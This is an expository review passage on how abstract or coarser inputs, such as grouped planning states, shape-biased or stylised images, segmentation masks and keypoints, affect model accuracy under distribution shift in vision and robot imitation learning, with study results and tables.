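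Experiments confirm that when data is scarce, a coarser input can do better even on the training distribution. In *Improving UCT Planning via Approximate Homomorphisms*, Jiang, Singh and Lewis (2014) studied a program that simulates many possible futures (trajectories) before each move. In one task, where an agent crossed a grid while the wind kept changing direction, they varied how coarsely the program grouped similar situations and allowed it between 50 and 2,000 trajectories per move. The program earned more reward with coarser groupings when it had few trajectories, and with finer groupings when it had the most.

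In another of the paper's tasks, the grid contained a moving object that had no effect on the agent, so leaving it out of the description lost no useful information. Leaving it out helped at every number of trajectories tested, from 20 to 500, but only slightly at either end of that range. With few trajectories, the program rarely tried an action twice in the same situation even without the object, and with many, it played almost perfectly either way.

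The question for a designer is how much data justifies a finer input. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from a bound on the loss that is proportional to the sum of an approximation error and an estimation error. The estimation error is

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{2n|\mathcal A|}{\delta}},$$

where $m$ is the number of samples for the least-sampled combination of abstract state and action, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Suppose 20,000 samples are spread evenly over two actions, and $\delta$ is 0.05. Going from 10 abstract states to 1,000 reduces $m$ from 1,000 to 10 and makes the estimation error 13 times as large. A factor of 10 comes from the thinner data and only 1.3 from the logarithm. A finer input is therefore costly mainly because each description has fewer examples.

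The designer can calculate the estimation error but not the approximation error, because that would require knowing the true task. Jiang and colleagues instead compare two maps, one of which refines the other. They estimate the long-term value of each action with the coarse map, then update these values once using the model built with the fine map. If the distinctions that the coarse map drops don't matter, the values hardly change. They choose the fine map only if the largest change is at least twice the fine map's estimation error. This threshold falls as data accumulate, so smaller real differences can justify the fine map.

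The method's loss bound is provably within a factor of order $1/(1-\gamma)$ of the better map's bound. For a longer series of maps, the method starts with the coarsest and works towards the finest. Each map has to refine the one before, so the method can't choose between a map that keeps only a tomato's colour and one that keeps only its outline.

This guarantee doesn't carry over to shifted data, because it assumes that every combination of state and action could appear in the training data and that the agent will face the same task afterwards. In the hot-and-cold game, long histories worked well from the training positions, so a comparison on those positions gives no reason to reject them. A designer who expects longer journeys could train on the shortest ones available and choose the input by testing on the longest, but this would test a much smaller shift than the one from three steps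 to 50.

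## Shape, texture and simplified images

It's harder to say which details a model can do without in photographs than in the hot-and-cold game, where a designer can work out what the agent needs to remember. A common proposal is to keep the shapes of objects and discard their surface appearance, since a cat has the same outline in a photograph and in a drawing, but not the same fur. Most experiments on this idea train a network on simplified images and then test it on images with all their detail, so they give only indirect evidence about models that receive simplified images in use.

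### A cat with the skin of an elephant

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers, recognise objects mostly by texture. The common view at the time was that these networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The paper defines texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as fur or a mass of bottles, and shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form.

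The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings. This didn't settle the question, because the networks had learned only from photographs and might have failed on any unfamiliar kind of picture. The researchers therefore used style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict. One has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The four networks under test had classified all the source images correctly, so a network that missed the cat had recognised that same cat in the original image. People saw each image for a fraction of a second and picked one of 16 categories, with no hint whether shape or texture was the right answer.

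When an answer matched the shape or the texture, people named the shape 95.9% of the time. The four networks did so between 17.2% (VGG-16) and 42.9% (AlexNet) of the time, with ResNet-50, which the later experiments used, at 22.1%. These percentages exclude the substantial share of images whose answers matched neither. The texture bias was weaker when the researchers cut textures to an object's outline instead of using style transfer, so its size depends on how the conflicting images are made.

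Texture is a good cue on familiar data, as the argument for abstraction assumes. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and so unable to use an object's overall shape, still had the right class among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

### Training on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The network still receives a full image with a texture, so stylising is not an abstraction map, but it changes what the network can learn from the texture. A ResNet-50 trained on these images gave the shape's class in 81% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, up from 22%.

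The table shows what happened to accuracy on ordinary photographs and to the error on the corrupted ones in ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary only | 76.7% | 73.8 |

Training on stylised images alone lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 16 points and did not reduce the average error on corrupted ones. The error fell from 79.8 to 71.2 for Gaussian noise, but rose from 74.7 to 88.8 for defocus blur and from 56.6 to 79.0 for changes in brightness. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the network had come to rely on sharp edges. Blur removes these, so contours are not a stable cue under every corruption.

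Training on both kinds of image reduced the corruption error by 7.4 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 1.5 points. Further training on ordinary photographs raised that accuracy to slightly above its original level, but also raised the corruption error by 4.5 points. The final network still did better than the ordinary one on both measures.

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improvement to the shape bias. But joint training also exposed the network to a much wider range of appearances, which could have helped by itself.

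### More shape bias without more robustness

Separating the two explanations requires a way to increase shape bias without adding a variety of styles. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) used an edge detector to turn each training photograph into a black-and-white edge map. They trained small networks on 20 ImageNet classes, first with one kind of altered image, then with altered and ordinary images together. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so ID accuracy can't explain how they differ under corruption.

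They also randomised style inside the network when it trained on ordinary photographs. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a feature map $X$ (the output of one of the network's filters across the image) carry much of an image's style, so they replaced both with random values:

$$\hat X=\hat\sigma\,\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}+\hat\mu,\qquad \hat\sigma\sim U(0.1,\,1),\quad \hat\mu\sim U(-1,\,1).$$

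The network trained on edge maps gave the shape as its answer for 193 of 400 conflicting images with this step and 155 without it.

The next table compares the networks' answers on 100 conflicting images with their average accuracy on the corruptions.

| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
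| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The most robust network gave fewer shape answers than any other except the one trained without altered images. Across the six networks, the correlation between shape answers and accuracy under corruption is −0.04. The four networks that were trained on stylised images were all more accurate than the two that were not, and styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that variety in appearance makes the networks robust and that shape bias is mostly a by-product.

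This is strong evidence against the explanation that Geirhos and colleagues gave for robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions. It doesn't rule out a benefit under shifts that remove texture, such as from photographs to sketches, and Mummadi and colleagues leave other shifts to future work. The networks also received ordinary pixels in the test, whereas the performance of a classifier tested on edge maps would depend on how well the edge detector works on noisy images.

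In another experiment, the researchers kept the filters of an ordinary network fixed and retrained only the scale and offset that its normalisation layers apply to each feature. Retraining on blurred images raised accuracy on such images from 43.0% to 77.3%. This suggests that the network already computed features that survive blur but gave them too little weight. The gain isn't evidence of robustness to new shifts, because the training used the same corruption as the test.

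### Learning "same" and "different" from plain shapes

Simpler training images had a much larger effect in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned networks to decide whether two objects in an image are identical. They made four sets of images: random closed curves ("squiggles"), handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of real objects on a white background. The first two sets have no colour or texture. No test object appeared in training.

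A vision transformer pretrained with CLIP on images and captions performed best. The table shows its median percentage accuracy over five runs, where chance is 50%.

| Fine-tuned on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

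Networks trained on coloured shapes or photographs were perfect on new objects of the same kind but no better than chance on squiggles. Networks trained on squiggles did well on everything, although one run in five was substantially worse.

Only the training images were abstract. The squiggle-trained network was tested on coloured shapes and photographs with all their detail. The result therefore supports simplifying a model's training data, which is different from simplifying the inputs it receives in use.

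The test sets also favour shape. In all four, identical objects have the same shape and different objects have different shapes, so comparing shapes always works. Comparing colours works on two sets and fails on the other two. None of the four sets combined reliable colour with misleading shape, a combination that would have put squiggle training at a disadvantage.

Squiggles differ from photographs in more than colour and texture, so Tartaglini and colleagues ran a control with three versions of the same shapes: in colour, in greyscale and filled with uniform grey. A transformer trained from scratch on the coloured version scored 92.9% on new coloured shapes but only 62.6% on uniformly grey ones. The CLIP transformer was nearly perfect on all three versions, whichever one it was fine-tuned on. The lack of colour and texture therefore can't alone explain why the same kind of network, fine-tuned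 on coloured shapes, did no better than chance on squiggles. The difference between filled shapes and thin outlines may also matter.

The networks also differed in what they compared, which their near-perfect scores in the control did not reveal. When two objects had the same colour and texture but different shapes, the CLIP transformer fine-tuned on coloured shapes classified 89% of the pairs as identical. After fine-tuning on uniformly grey shapes, it made this mistake for only 2%. The choice of training images would therefore matter under a shift that separates colour from shape.

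### Photographs rebuilt from simple shapes

Li and Jiao (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Abstract Images and Visual Representations Learned from Them*, simplified the test images as well, using a program that approximates a photograph by adding simple geometric shapes, such as triangles, to a canvas one at a time. At each step, it generates random candidates, alters them repeatedly and keeps the one that brings the canvas closest to the photograph, measured by root mean square pixel error. The number of shapes sets the level of abstraction.

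They then trained and tested classifiers at each level on photographs from 100 classes:

| Shapes per image | ResNet-50 | MobileNetv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 29.0% |
| 30 | 43.8% | 40.0% |
| 50 | 50.4% | 44.9% |
| 100 | 57.1% | 50.8% |
| 500 | 65.6% | 58.9% |
| 1,000 | 68.6% | 61.5% |
| Original photograph | 72.1% | 64.4% |

These are ID accuracies, since the training and test images at each level have the same form. More detail always raised accuracy, but with diminishing returns. Going from 10 shapes to 100 improved ResNet-50's accuracy by almost 28 points, while going from 100 to 1,000 added fewer than 12.

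The benefit of detail also depended on the amount of data, as the trade-off between approximation and estimation error would suggest. With a fifth of the training images, MobileNetv2 did about equally well with 500 shapes (34.4%) and with photographs (34.1%). With all the training images, it did 5.5 points better with photographs. ResNet-50 did better with photographs for both amounts of data.

CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny and contain little fine detail. A small network lost only 12 points on this dataset when ten shapes replaced each photograph. Li and Jiao take this as evidence that losing fine detail is a main cause of the larger gaps elsewhere.

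In one experiment on object detection, where a model has to draw a box around each object and name it, training first on some simplified images gave better results than training first on photographs. Li and Jiao used the trained classifiers as starting points for detectors, then trained the detectors on ordinary photographs. With a detector called Faster R-CNN, starting from a classifier trained on photographs gave a mean average precision (the standard score for detectors) of about 27.1. Starting from a classifier trained on simplified images gave 21.8 with 10 shapes, 31.4 with 100 and 30.6 with 1,000, so the score was highest at moderate abstraction. Li and Jiao also mapped which image regions the detector used, and these were most concentrated on the objects at 100 shapes.

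But no level of abstraction beat photographs with SSD-Lite, a lighter detector, or in segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. These experiments measure transfer to another task, not accuracy under shift, because every detector learned from labelled photographs like those in its test. A test of shift could compare the two kinds of classifier on foggy photographs, with the simplified images made from the foggy ones.

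Geirhos and colleagues had also found that adding stylised images to ordinary training images raised an object detector's score from 70.7 to 74.0. They attributed this to the fact that a bounding box follows an object's overall shape. But training on stylised images alone gave a score of 70.6, so a stronger shape bias was not enough for detection either.

### Separating an object from its background

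A designer could also discard the background. In *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023) show why this helps under some shifts and hurts under others. They pasted objects from ten classes onto ten coloured backgrounds or ten kinds of scene, and usually gave each class its own background in training. One test put objects on random backgrounds. The other kept each class's background but corrupted the object with blur, fog or other effects.

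Models that were more accurate on random backgrounds tended to be less accurate on corrupted objects. Across 170 models for each dataset, the correlation between the two accuracies was −0.94 with coloured backgrounds and −0.88 with scenes. Training methods designed to make models ignore unstable cues improved accuracy on random backgrounds, but most of them lowered it on corrupted objects.

The second test makes it unusually easy for models that use the background to score well, because the background was perfectly paired with the correct answer. A model could have got every answer right while ignoring the object. With coloured backgrounds, models trained in the ordinary way scored 95.2% on corrupted objects, compared with 87.2% on intact objects in familiar data, where the pairing was looser.

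Ying and colleagues propose that a model should keep both kinds of information but store them separately. They call its features factorised if changing the object alters them in different directions from changing the background. One of their measures is

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{var}_{\mathrm{fg}\mid\mathrm{bg}}}{\mathrm{var}_{\mathrm{fg}}},$$

where $\mathrm{var}_{\mathrm{fg}}$ is the variance in the features when the object changes, and $\mathrm{var}_{\mathrm{fg}\mid\mathrm{bg}}$ is the part of that variance in the directions that represent the background. If the two are fully separate, the measure is 1. They also measured how much weight a model gives the object, by swapping first the object and then the background and subtracting the second change in the features from the first.

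These measures predicted a model's average accuracy on the two tests much better than its ID accuracy did. With coloured backgrounds, ID accuracy alone accounted for 19% of the variation between models. Adding the training method raised this to 51%, and adding the measures of separation and weight raised it to 96%. With scenes, the figures were 69%, 70% and 87%.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers rotated the features of trained networks so that the object's directions overlapped more with the background's. Accuracy on random backgrounds fell from 43.2% to 35.3%, but accuracy on corrupted objects rose from 82.5% to 87.4%. The average of the two fell by only 1.5 points. The intervention shows that separation affects how a network handles each shift, but it only weakly supports the claim that separation is necessary for handling both.

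Their training method adds two kinds of image to the ordinary ones. The first shows objects on random backgrounds, which teaches the network to recognise an object whatever the background. The second shows backgrounds with the object blacked out, and the network is trained to identify the background so that it retains this information. With scenes as backgrounds, the method raised accuracy by about two points on familiar data, 1.5 on random backgrounds and two on corrupted objects. With coloured backgrounds, it raised accuracy by 14 points on random backgrounds but lowered it by three on corrupted objects.

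To use the method, the designer needs to know which pixels belong to the object, either from annotations or from a segmentation model. The designer can keep the background but has to choose how much weight to give each kind of added image.

### Symbols in place of pictures

Replacing a picture with a list of facts about it is the most extreme way to discard appearance. *Pixels over Symbols* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares models that receive images with models that receive each object's category, identity, position, rotation and size as symbols and numbers. The tasks require a model to remember objects and decide whether they match.

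The study mainly measures similarity to human behaviour, not accuracy under shift. It correlates a model's probability of answering each trial correctly with the share of people who did. On average, this correlation was 0.199 higher for models given images than for versions of the symbolic models with roughly the same accuracy. People tend to make mistakes on particular images, but the symbolic input doesn't show which objects are easy to confuse, because every identity in it is equally different from every other.

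When fully trained, the symbolic models were 93% to 99% accurate on new views of familiar objects, and the models with images were 70% to 81% accurate. This is consistent with the rule that an abstraction can't add information, because the symbols are correct labels that come with the dataset. A model with images has to work out what those labels state from the pixels, sometimes from a difficult angle.

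Bai and colleagues deliberately did not test new objects, the shift that would have been most informative here. Their symbolic input has 64 positions for identity, one for each object, and training never adjusts the weights of a position that is always zero. The symbolic models would therefore have received no useful information about the identity of an object missing from training. The image models use a pretrained vision network, which produces informative features for unfamiliar objects too. The coarser input would have been at a disadvantage on this shift because its vocabulary was fixed in advance.

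## Keypoints, masks and depth maps as inputs to robots

Robots often receive the abstract input in use as well as in training, unlike most networks trained on simplified photographs. A robot arm that packs tomatoes, for example, could base its movements on the pixels of a camera image, or a separate program, the extractor, could first reduce the image to a few points on the tomato and the crate. If the arm receives only these points, the colour of the table can't directly affect its movements, but the arm also can't detect when a point is in the wrong place.

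### From camera image to movement

In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the robot's policy learns to predict their actions. Let $x$ be the camera image and $s$ the position of the robot's joints and gripper. A policy that takes raw images computes its action as $\pi(x,s)$, and a policy that takes extracted input computes it as $\pi(e(x),s)$. The extractor $e$ is usually a large vision network that other researchers trained on other data, and it stays fixed while the policy learns.

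Three kinds of extracted input are common. A segmentation mask labels each pixel with the object it belongs to, so it keeps outlines and drops colour and texture. A depth map gives each pixel's distance from the camera, so it keeps the geometry of the scene, including the shapes of irrelevant objects. A keypoint is the position of one chosen spot, such as the heel of a shoe, and a few keypoints leave out nearly everything else.

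To extract a keypoint, a person first marks the spot in a single reference image. The vision network computes a feature vector $F(p)$ for every pixel $p$ of a new image, and the extractor picks the pixel whose features are most similar to the features $f$ of the marked spot:

$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\ \frac{f\cdot F(p)}{\|f\|\,\|F(p)\|}.$$

This formula always returns a pixel, even when the gripper hides the heel.

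### Adding extracted inputs to the image

Early experiments gave agents extracted inputs in addition to the image. Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019), in *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, trained agents in two computer games to drive through a city, ride a dirt bike along a trail and fight opponents in a maze. Some agents saw only the image, while others also received depth maps, segmentation masks and other descriptions of the scene.

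In the driving task, agents with and without the extra inputs did about equally well on the training routes. In new areas, the agents with the extra inputs did better, even with a tenth of the driving experience. They still did better when a small network predicted the extra inputs from the image, instead of the game supplying them. Depth and segmentation helped most individually, and using all the inputs together helped more.

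These agents kept the image, so their input was not coarser. As with the attributes added to the CelebA photographs, the result supports adding an abstract description but is little evidence about the effect of removing detail. Sax and colleagues (2018) independently found that such representations improved generalisation for agents navigating indoor scenes, but only if the representations suited the task.

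### Five tasks with three kinds of input

Lips, Moletta and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Capabilities, Design Choices and Limitations of Keypoint Imitation Learning*, compared policies that received different inputs in place of the colour image. The robots' tasks were to put a shoe on a tray, put a mug on a tray, tip a bottle over a cup, drop a pen into a box and place a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, the researchers recorded 50 demonstrations with two different objects in one scene. All the policies were diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a short sequence of movements.

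One policy received the colour image. Another, S²-diffusion (Yang et al., 2025), received a depth map and segmentation masks that vision networks estimate from the colour image. The keypoint policies received the 3D positions of three to six points per object. The researchers extracted these points by matching them in every image, by matching them only inside a mask of the object, or by matching them in the first image and then tracking them.

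The tests used familiar objects in the familiar scene, three to five new objects per task, and scenes with distracting objects and a differently coloured surface. The table gives success rates.

| Input | In distribution | New objects | Changed scene | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 74% | 56% | 10% | 47% |
| Depth map and masks | 80% | 74% | 66% | 73% |
| Keypoints, matched in every image | 88% | 68% | 70% | 75% |
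| Keypoints, matched inside masks | 76% | 70% | 64% | 70% |
| Keypoints, tracked | 76% | 74% | 74% | 75% |

When the scene changed, the image policy almost stopped working, even though it was trained with random colour changes, while the tracked keypoints were hardly affected. The new objects and new scenes are different kinds of change with no common scale, so the columns don't show how success falls as a shift gets larger.

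Each figure for a single kind of test rests on 50 attempts (rollouts), ten per task. To make the comparison fair, the researchers overlaid a reference image on the current view and moved the objects by hand to match it, so every policy started from the same scenes. For the totals of 150 rollouts, they give 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals. With $k$ successes in $n$ rollouts, the limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ of this interval satisfy

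$$P(X\ge k\mid p_L)=0.025,\qquad P(X\le k\mid p_U)=0.025,$$

where $X$ is the number of successes in $n$ independent attempts with the given success rate. The interval is 38% to 55% for images, 66% to 80% for depth and masks, and 68% to 82% for keypoints matched in every image. Both abstract inputs therefore did better than images overall, but the data can't separate them from each other.

The same formula gives much wider intervals for the 50 rollouts of a single kind of test. In distribution, the intervals are 60% to 85% for images and 76% to 95% for keypoints matched in every image, so the keypoints' 14-point lead could be chance. The intervals also overlap with new objects. Under scene changes, they are 3% to 22% for images and 55% to 82% for keypoints, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs.

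### Why keypoints cost nothing in the familiar scene

The image policy did not lead in the familiar scene, as it should have if detail helps near the training distribution. One reason is probably that estimation error is large with only 50 demonstrations. The image policy had to learn from them both where the shoe is and what to do with it. The extractors could already locate the shoe, because they had learned from far more images than any of the policies.

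The keypoint policies also had information that the image policy lacked, because a depth sensor supplied the third coordinate of each point. Their input was therefore not strictly an abstraction of the colour image. But S²-diffusion estimates its depth map and masks from the colour image alone, and it too performed no worse in distribution, so the sensor can't be the whole explanation.

Whether keypoints are enough also depends on the task. A robot can put any mug on a tray without knowing the mug's colour. If it had to sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, it couldn't tell them apart from keypoints alone, because keypoints don't record colour, and more demonstrations wouldn't help.

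Training on coordinates also makes some kinds of data augmentation easier. Lips and colleagues added noise to the keypoints, and shifted and rotated whole scenes along with the demonstrated movements. On the pen and mouse tasks, the keypoint policy succeeded in 77% of rollouts with this augmentation and in 42% without it. The image policy, trained with random crops, noise and colour changes, succeeded in 52%.

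The keypoint policy succeeded in 8 of 20 in-distribution rollouts and the image policy in 15 of 20. Under scene changes, the keypoint policy succeeded in 5 of 20 and the image policy in 1 of 20. This matches the expected pattern, but only the image policy had augmentation in this comparison, which makes it unequal, and nearly all of the keypoint policy's loss came from the mouse task.

Adding a little detail to a keypoint policy's input can also make it fail, both in and out of distribution. When the researchers gave the policy each keypoint's similarity scores as well as its position, success on the shoe and mug tasks fell from 85% to 7%, and in distribution from 20 of 20 rollouts to 2 of 20. They suspect that the network memorised the scores because augmentation kept changing the positions, making them harder to memorise. Without augmentation, success with the scores included rose back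 to 65%.

### Whether more demonstrations would help images

The image policy might catch up with more data. Lips and colleagues found that their image policies did slightly better than those in earlier keypoint studies, and they attribute this to having more demonstrations. But all 50 demonstrations of each task came from one scene, and more demonstrations recorded there would still include only one table.

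Work on larger datasets suggests that the variety of training data matters more than the quantity. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu et al., 2025) found that success in new settings rose roughly as a power law with the number of training environments and objects. More demonstrations in the same environments soon added little. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reported in 2025 that its image-based policy π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data.

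The 10% success rate under scene changes therefore applies to image policies trained on a small amount of data from one scene, not to image policies in general. Neither result shows whether keypoints would still have an advantage with varied data, because neither compares the two kinds of policy after training on the same large dataset. Lips and colleagues propose an easier test, which is to vary the scenes in the demonstrations with an image generator and see whether the difference persists.

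### Letting training choose the keypoints

A person chose the keypoints in the five-task study. Zhang, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *ATK*, developed a method that chooses them during training. It scatters candidate points over an image and learns which ones to keep at the same time as it learns the policy. If $K$ is the set of candidate positions, $m$ a list of ones and zeros that keeps or drops each point, and $a$ the demonstrator's action, training minimises

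$$-\log\pi(a\mid m\odot K)+\alpha\,\|m\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor predictions of the action, and the second adds a penalty for every point kept. This tends to remove points that don't help to predict the action or that the tracker can't follow reliably.

The researchers tested this on four kitchen tasks with 30 to 80 demonstrations each. They ran 20 trials per task under each condition, first with only the objects' positions changed, then with new backgrounds, then with distracting objects as well, and finally with altered lighting too. Averaged over the tasks, the success rates were:

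| Input | New positions | New backgrounds | Distractors added | Lighting altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 43% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Depth map | 21% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| All candidate keypoints | 5% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Selected keypoints | 81% | 80% | 74% | 55% |

The selected keypoints were ahead at every size of shift, when size is measured by the number of things changed. Their lead over images grew from 39 points to 74 when the background changed.

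The low scores for the full set of candidate keypoints show that replacing pixels with points isn't enough. The full set contains much more than the selected points, yet it did worse than colour images even when only the positions changed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to redundant points that vary a lot. Randomly choosing as many points as in the selected set gave a success rate of zero throughout. Points that the language model GPT-4 chose worked for two tasks and failed completely on the other two.

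The results also suggest that the right input depends on the task. With only positions changed, the colour-image policy folded a towel in 60% of trials and the depth policy never did. The depth policy did better at filling a pan, succeeding in 50% of trials compared with 25% for the colour-image policy. A towel lying flat barely differs in depth from the counter, which may explain why the depth policy failed to fold it.

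### How few points are enough

*AFFORD2ACT* (Singh, Torshizi and colleagues, 2025) reduced each 224-by-224-pixel image to 19 keypoints, or 38 numbers. Four points mark the gripper, and up to 15 mark the part of the object that the action involves, such as the handle for "hold". A vision network finds this part from a text prompt. The researchers trained a separate policy for each of six tasks, including pouring, cutting and stirring, with 40 demonstrations per task.

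The keypoint policies succeeded in 92% of trials with familiar objects. Their success rate was 84% with new objects of the same category, 82% with new categories that had similar parts, 84% with new backgrounds or lighting, and 78% with distractors. Policies that used colour images did worse in both familiar and new settings, and their performance fell more when the researchers reduced the number of demonstrations.

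In the familiar trials, the image policies grasped the object only 24% of the time but completed the final motion 32% of the time, so they sometimes made the pouring or cutting motion without having grasped anything. The keypoint policies grasped the object in 88% of these trials and completed the final motion in 86%.

Some of the 19 keypoints are more useful than others, so the policy learns a weight for each and shifts weight between them as the task proceeds, for instance from the blade to the handle when it cuts. When the researchers gave all the keypoints equal weight, the success rate fell from 92% to 52%.

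### From a human hand to a robot gripper

Keypoints can also give two different bodies, such as a human hand and a robot gripper, the same description. In *Point Policy* (Haldar and Pinto, 2025), the robot learned eight tasks from 190 videos of people doing them, with no robot demonstrations. The method locates the person's thumb and index finger, converts their position into that of a gripper, and describes the gripper by a set of points. When the robot performs a task, the method describes its real gripper in the same way.

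The policy succeeded in 106 of 120 trials with familiar objects and 82 of 110 with new ones. With background clutter, successes fell from 54 to 50 of 60 trials with familiar objects and from 49 to 43 of 60 with new ones. A policy using colour images succeeded in one of the 120 trials with familiar objects and none of those with new ones.

This comparison greatly exaggerates the advantage of keypoints under ordinary shifts. The image policy was trained only on images of human hands, so the metal gripper was new to it even in "familiar" trials. The keypoint policy did not face this change, because Haldar and Pinto designed its input to look the same for a hand and a gripper. The experiment does show that a well-chosen abstraction can achieve a lot when designers know exactly what will change.

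### Replacing the robot with a black shape

Lepert, Doshi and Bohg (2025), in *SHADOW*, tested whether the robot's appearance matters. They replaced the robot's pixels with a solid black shape, in both training and use, and left the rest of the image unchanged. Success did not differ significantly on any task, either in simulation, with 100 rollouts per task, or on a real robot, with 25. The robot's colour and texture were irrelevant to these tasks, so removing them did not significantly reduce success in distribution.

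Blacking out the robot's pixels didn't help a policy work on a different robot. On a simulated block-stacking task, a policy trained on the blacked-out images succeeded in 94% of rollouts on the robot it was trained on, 2% on a second robot and none on a third. The black shape still showed the robot's outline, which differed between robots.

Lepert and colleagues therefore overlaid the outlines of both robots in training and in use, so that the combined shape is nearly the same whichever robot is working. With this change, success rates on the three robots were 98%, 97% and 97%.

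The program calculates the outlines from the robot's design, its joint angles and the camera's position, so it needs no learned extractor. It does need the camera's position to be accurate. When the researchers added random errors to that position, with standard deviations of one centimetre and five degrees, success at placing a mug fell from 98% to 64%. Doubling the errors reduced it to 20%. On a task with a hexagonal block, which demanded more precision, the smaller errors reduced success from 76% to 16%.

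### Whether the extractor only moves the shift

The main objection to abstract inputs in robotics is that a learned extractor has its own training distribution. A change that would have caused errors in the policy may instead cause the extractor to produce wrong keypoints, which the policy then acts on.

The success of keypoints in changed scenes partly answers this objection. A red table is far from the training data of a policy trained only with a white one, but it is probably close to something in the training data of a vision network trained on a vast range of images. Moving the distribution shift from the policy to the extractor helps when the extractor's training data cover more variation than the policy's in whatever has changed, such as the table's colour.

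Object orientation is a case where it isn't broad enough. In their main experiment, Lips and colleagues kept all objects within 30 degrees of a standard orientation, as earlier keypoint studies had done. They then made versions of the pen and mouse tasks in which objects could point in any direction and the gripper had to approach at the right angle. The table gives successes out of 20.

| Input | In distribution | New objects | Changed scene |
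|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Depth map and masks | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Keypoints, matched in every image | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Keypoints, tracked | 11 | 8 | 10 |

Images now did better than keypoints in the familiar scene and with new objects, but worse in changed scenes. The claim predicts this pattern, although the samples are small. However, the keypoints failed because the extractor put them in the wrong places, as its features cope poorly with large rotations, rather than because the task needed colour or texture, which is the cause in the general argument.

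Depth maps and masks did best in the first two columns and tied for best in the third, which shows that abstraction itself was not the problem. A mask extractor only has to find the mouse, whereas a keypoint extractor also has to tell the mouse's front from its back. A more detailed description of the object can therefore be less reliable.

Occlusion causes a different kind of error. Matching a keypoint separately in each image often fails when something covers the spot. Tracking handles short occlusions better, but the points drift if the object stays hidden too long, and they can jump to a similar object that passes in front. In the five-task study, the robots also missed grasps when the keypoints looked accurate, so the extractor didn't cause every failure.

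Distractors can affect the extractor even though the policy never sees them. In *AFFORD2ACT*, the most common failure began with a faulty mask of the part the robot should use, which put keypoints in the wrong place. In one case, the gripper collided with the spatula it was supposed to pick up. Singh and colleagues also found that clutter and moving people could disturb the tracking.

An extractor may work by relying on an unstable cue, such as an object's prominence. When Lips and colleagues gave the robot two shoes or two pens to handle, simple matching did surprisingly well because the keypoints tended to land on the most prominent object, which happened to be the one the demonstrators always handled first. The researchers expect the method to break down when the robot has to start with a less prominent object.

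The *ATK* experiments show the same weakness when the simulated and real results are compared. In simulation, the keypoint policy picked up a piece of sushi in 89% of trials, and this figure was the same under every visual change, which suggests that the changes didn't affect its input. On the real robot, success fell from 85% with new positions to 45% with new backgrounds, distractors and lighting. Zhang and colleagues note that flashing lights and occlusion can disrupt the tracking, and that points in a flat image depend on the camera's viewpoint.

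Small errors can matter as much as large ones. *Point Policy* uses two camera views to calculate each point's distance. When Haldar and Pinto used a depth sensor instead, success on three tasks fell from 54 of 60 trials to none. Lips and colleagues found such sensors precise enough for their own tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that *Point Policy* also derives the demonstrated movements from the points' positions, so noise in the depth corrupts both its inputs and the movements it learns to reproduce.

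If designers know which changes to expect, they can train the extractor on them. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *DexKnot* for a robot that ties knots in plastic bags, which change shape with every touch. They marked ten points on the handles of six bags, deformed the bags by hand in 117 videos, and trained a network to recognise the same points in every shape. The policy itself needed only 54 demonstrations, and it generalised better to twisted and leaning handles than a policy that received the full cloud of measured surface points. The extra videos were easy to collect because nobody had to operate the robot, but they prepare the extractor only for shapes like those the researchers thought to make.

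## Physical quantities chosen to stay stable under shift

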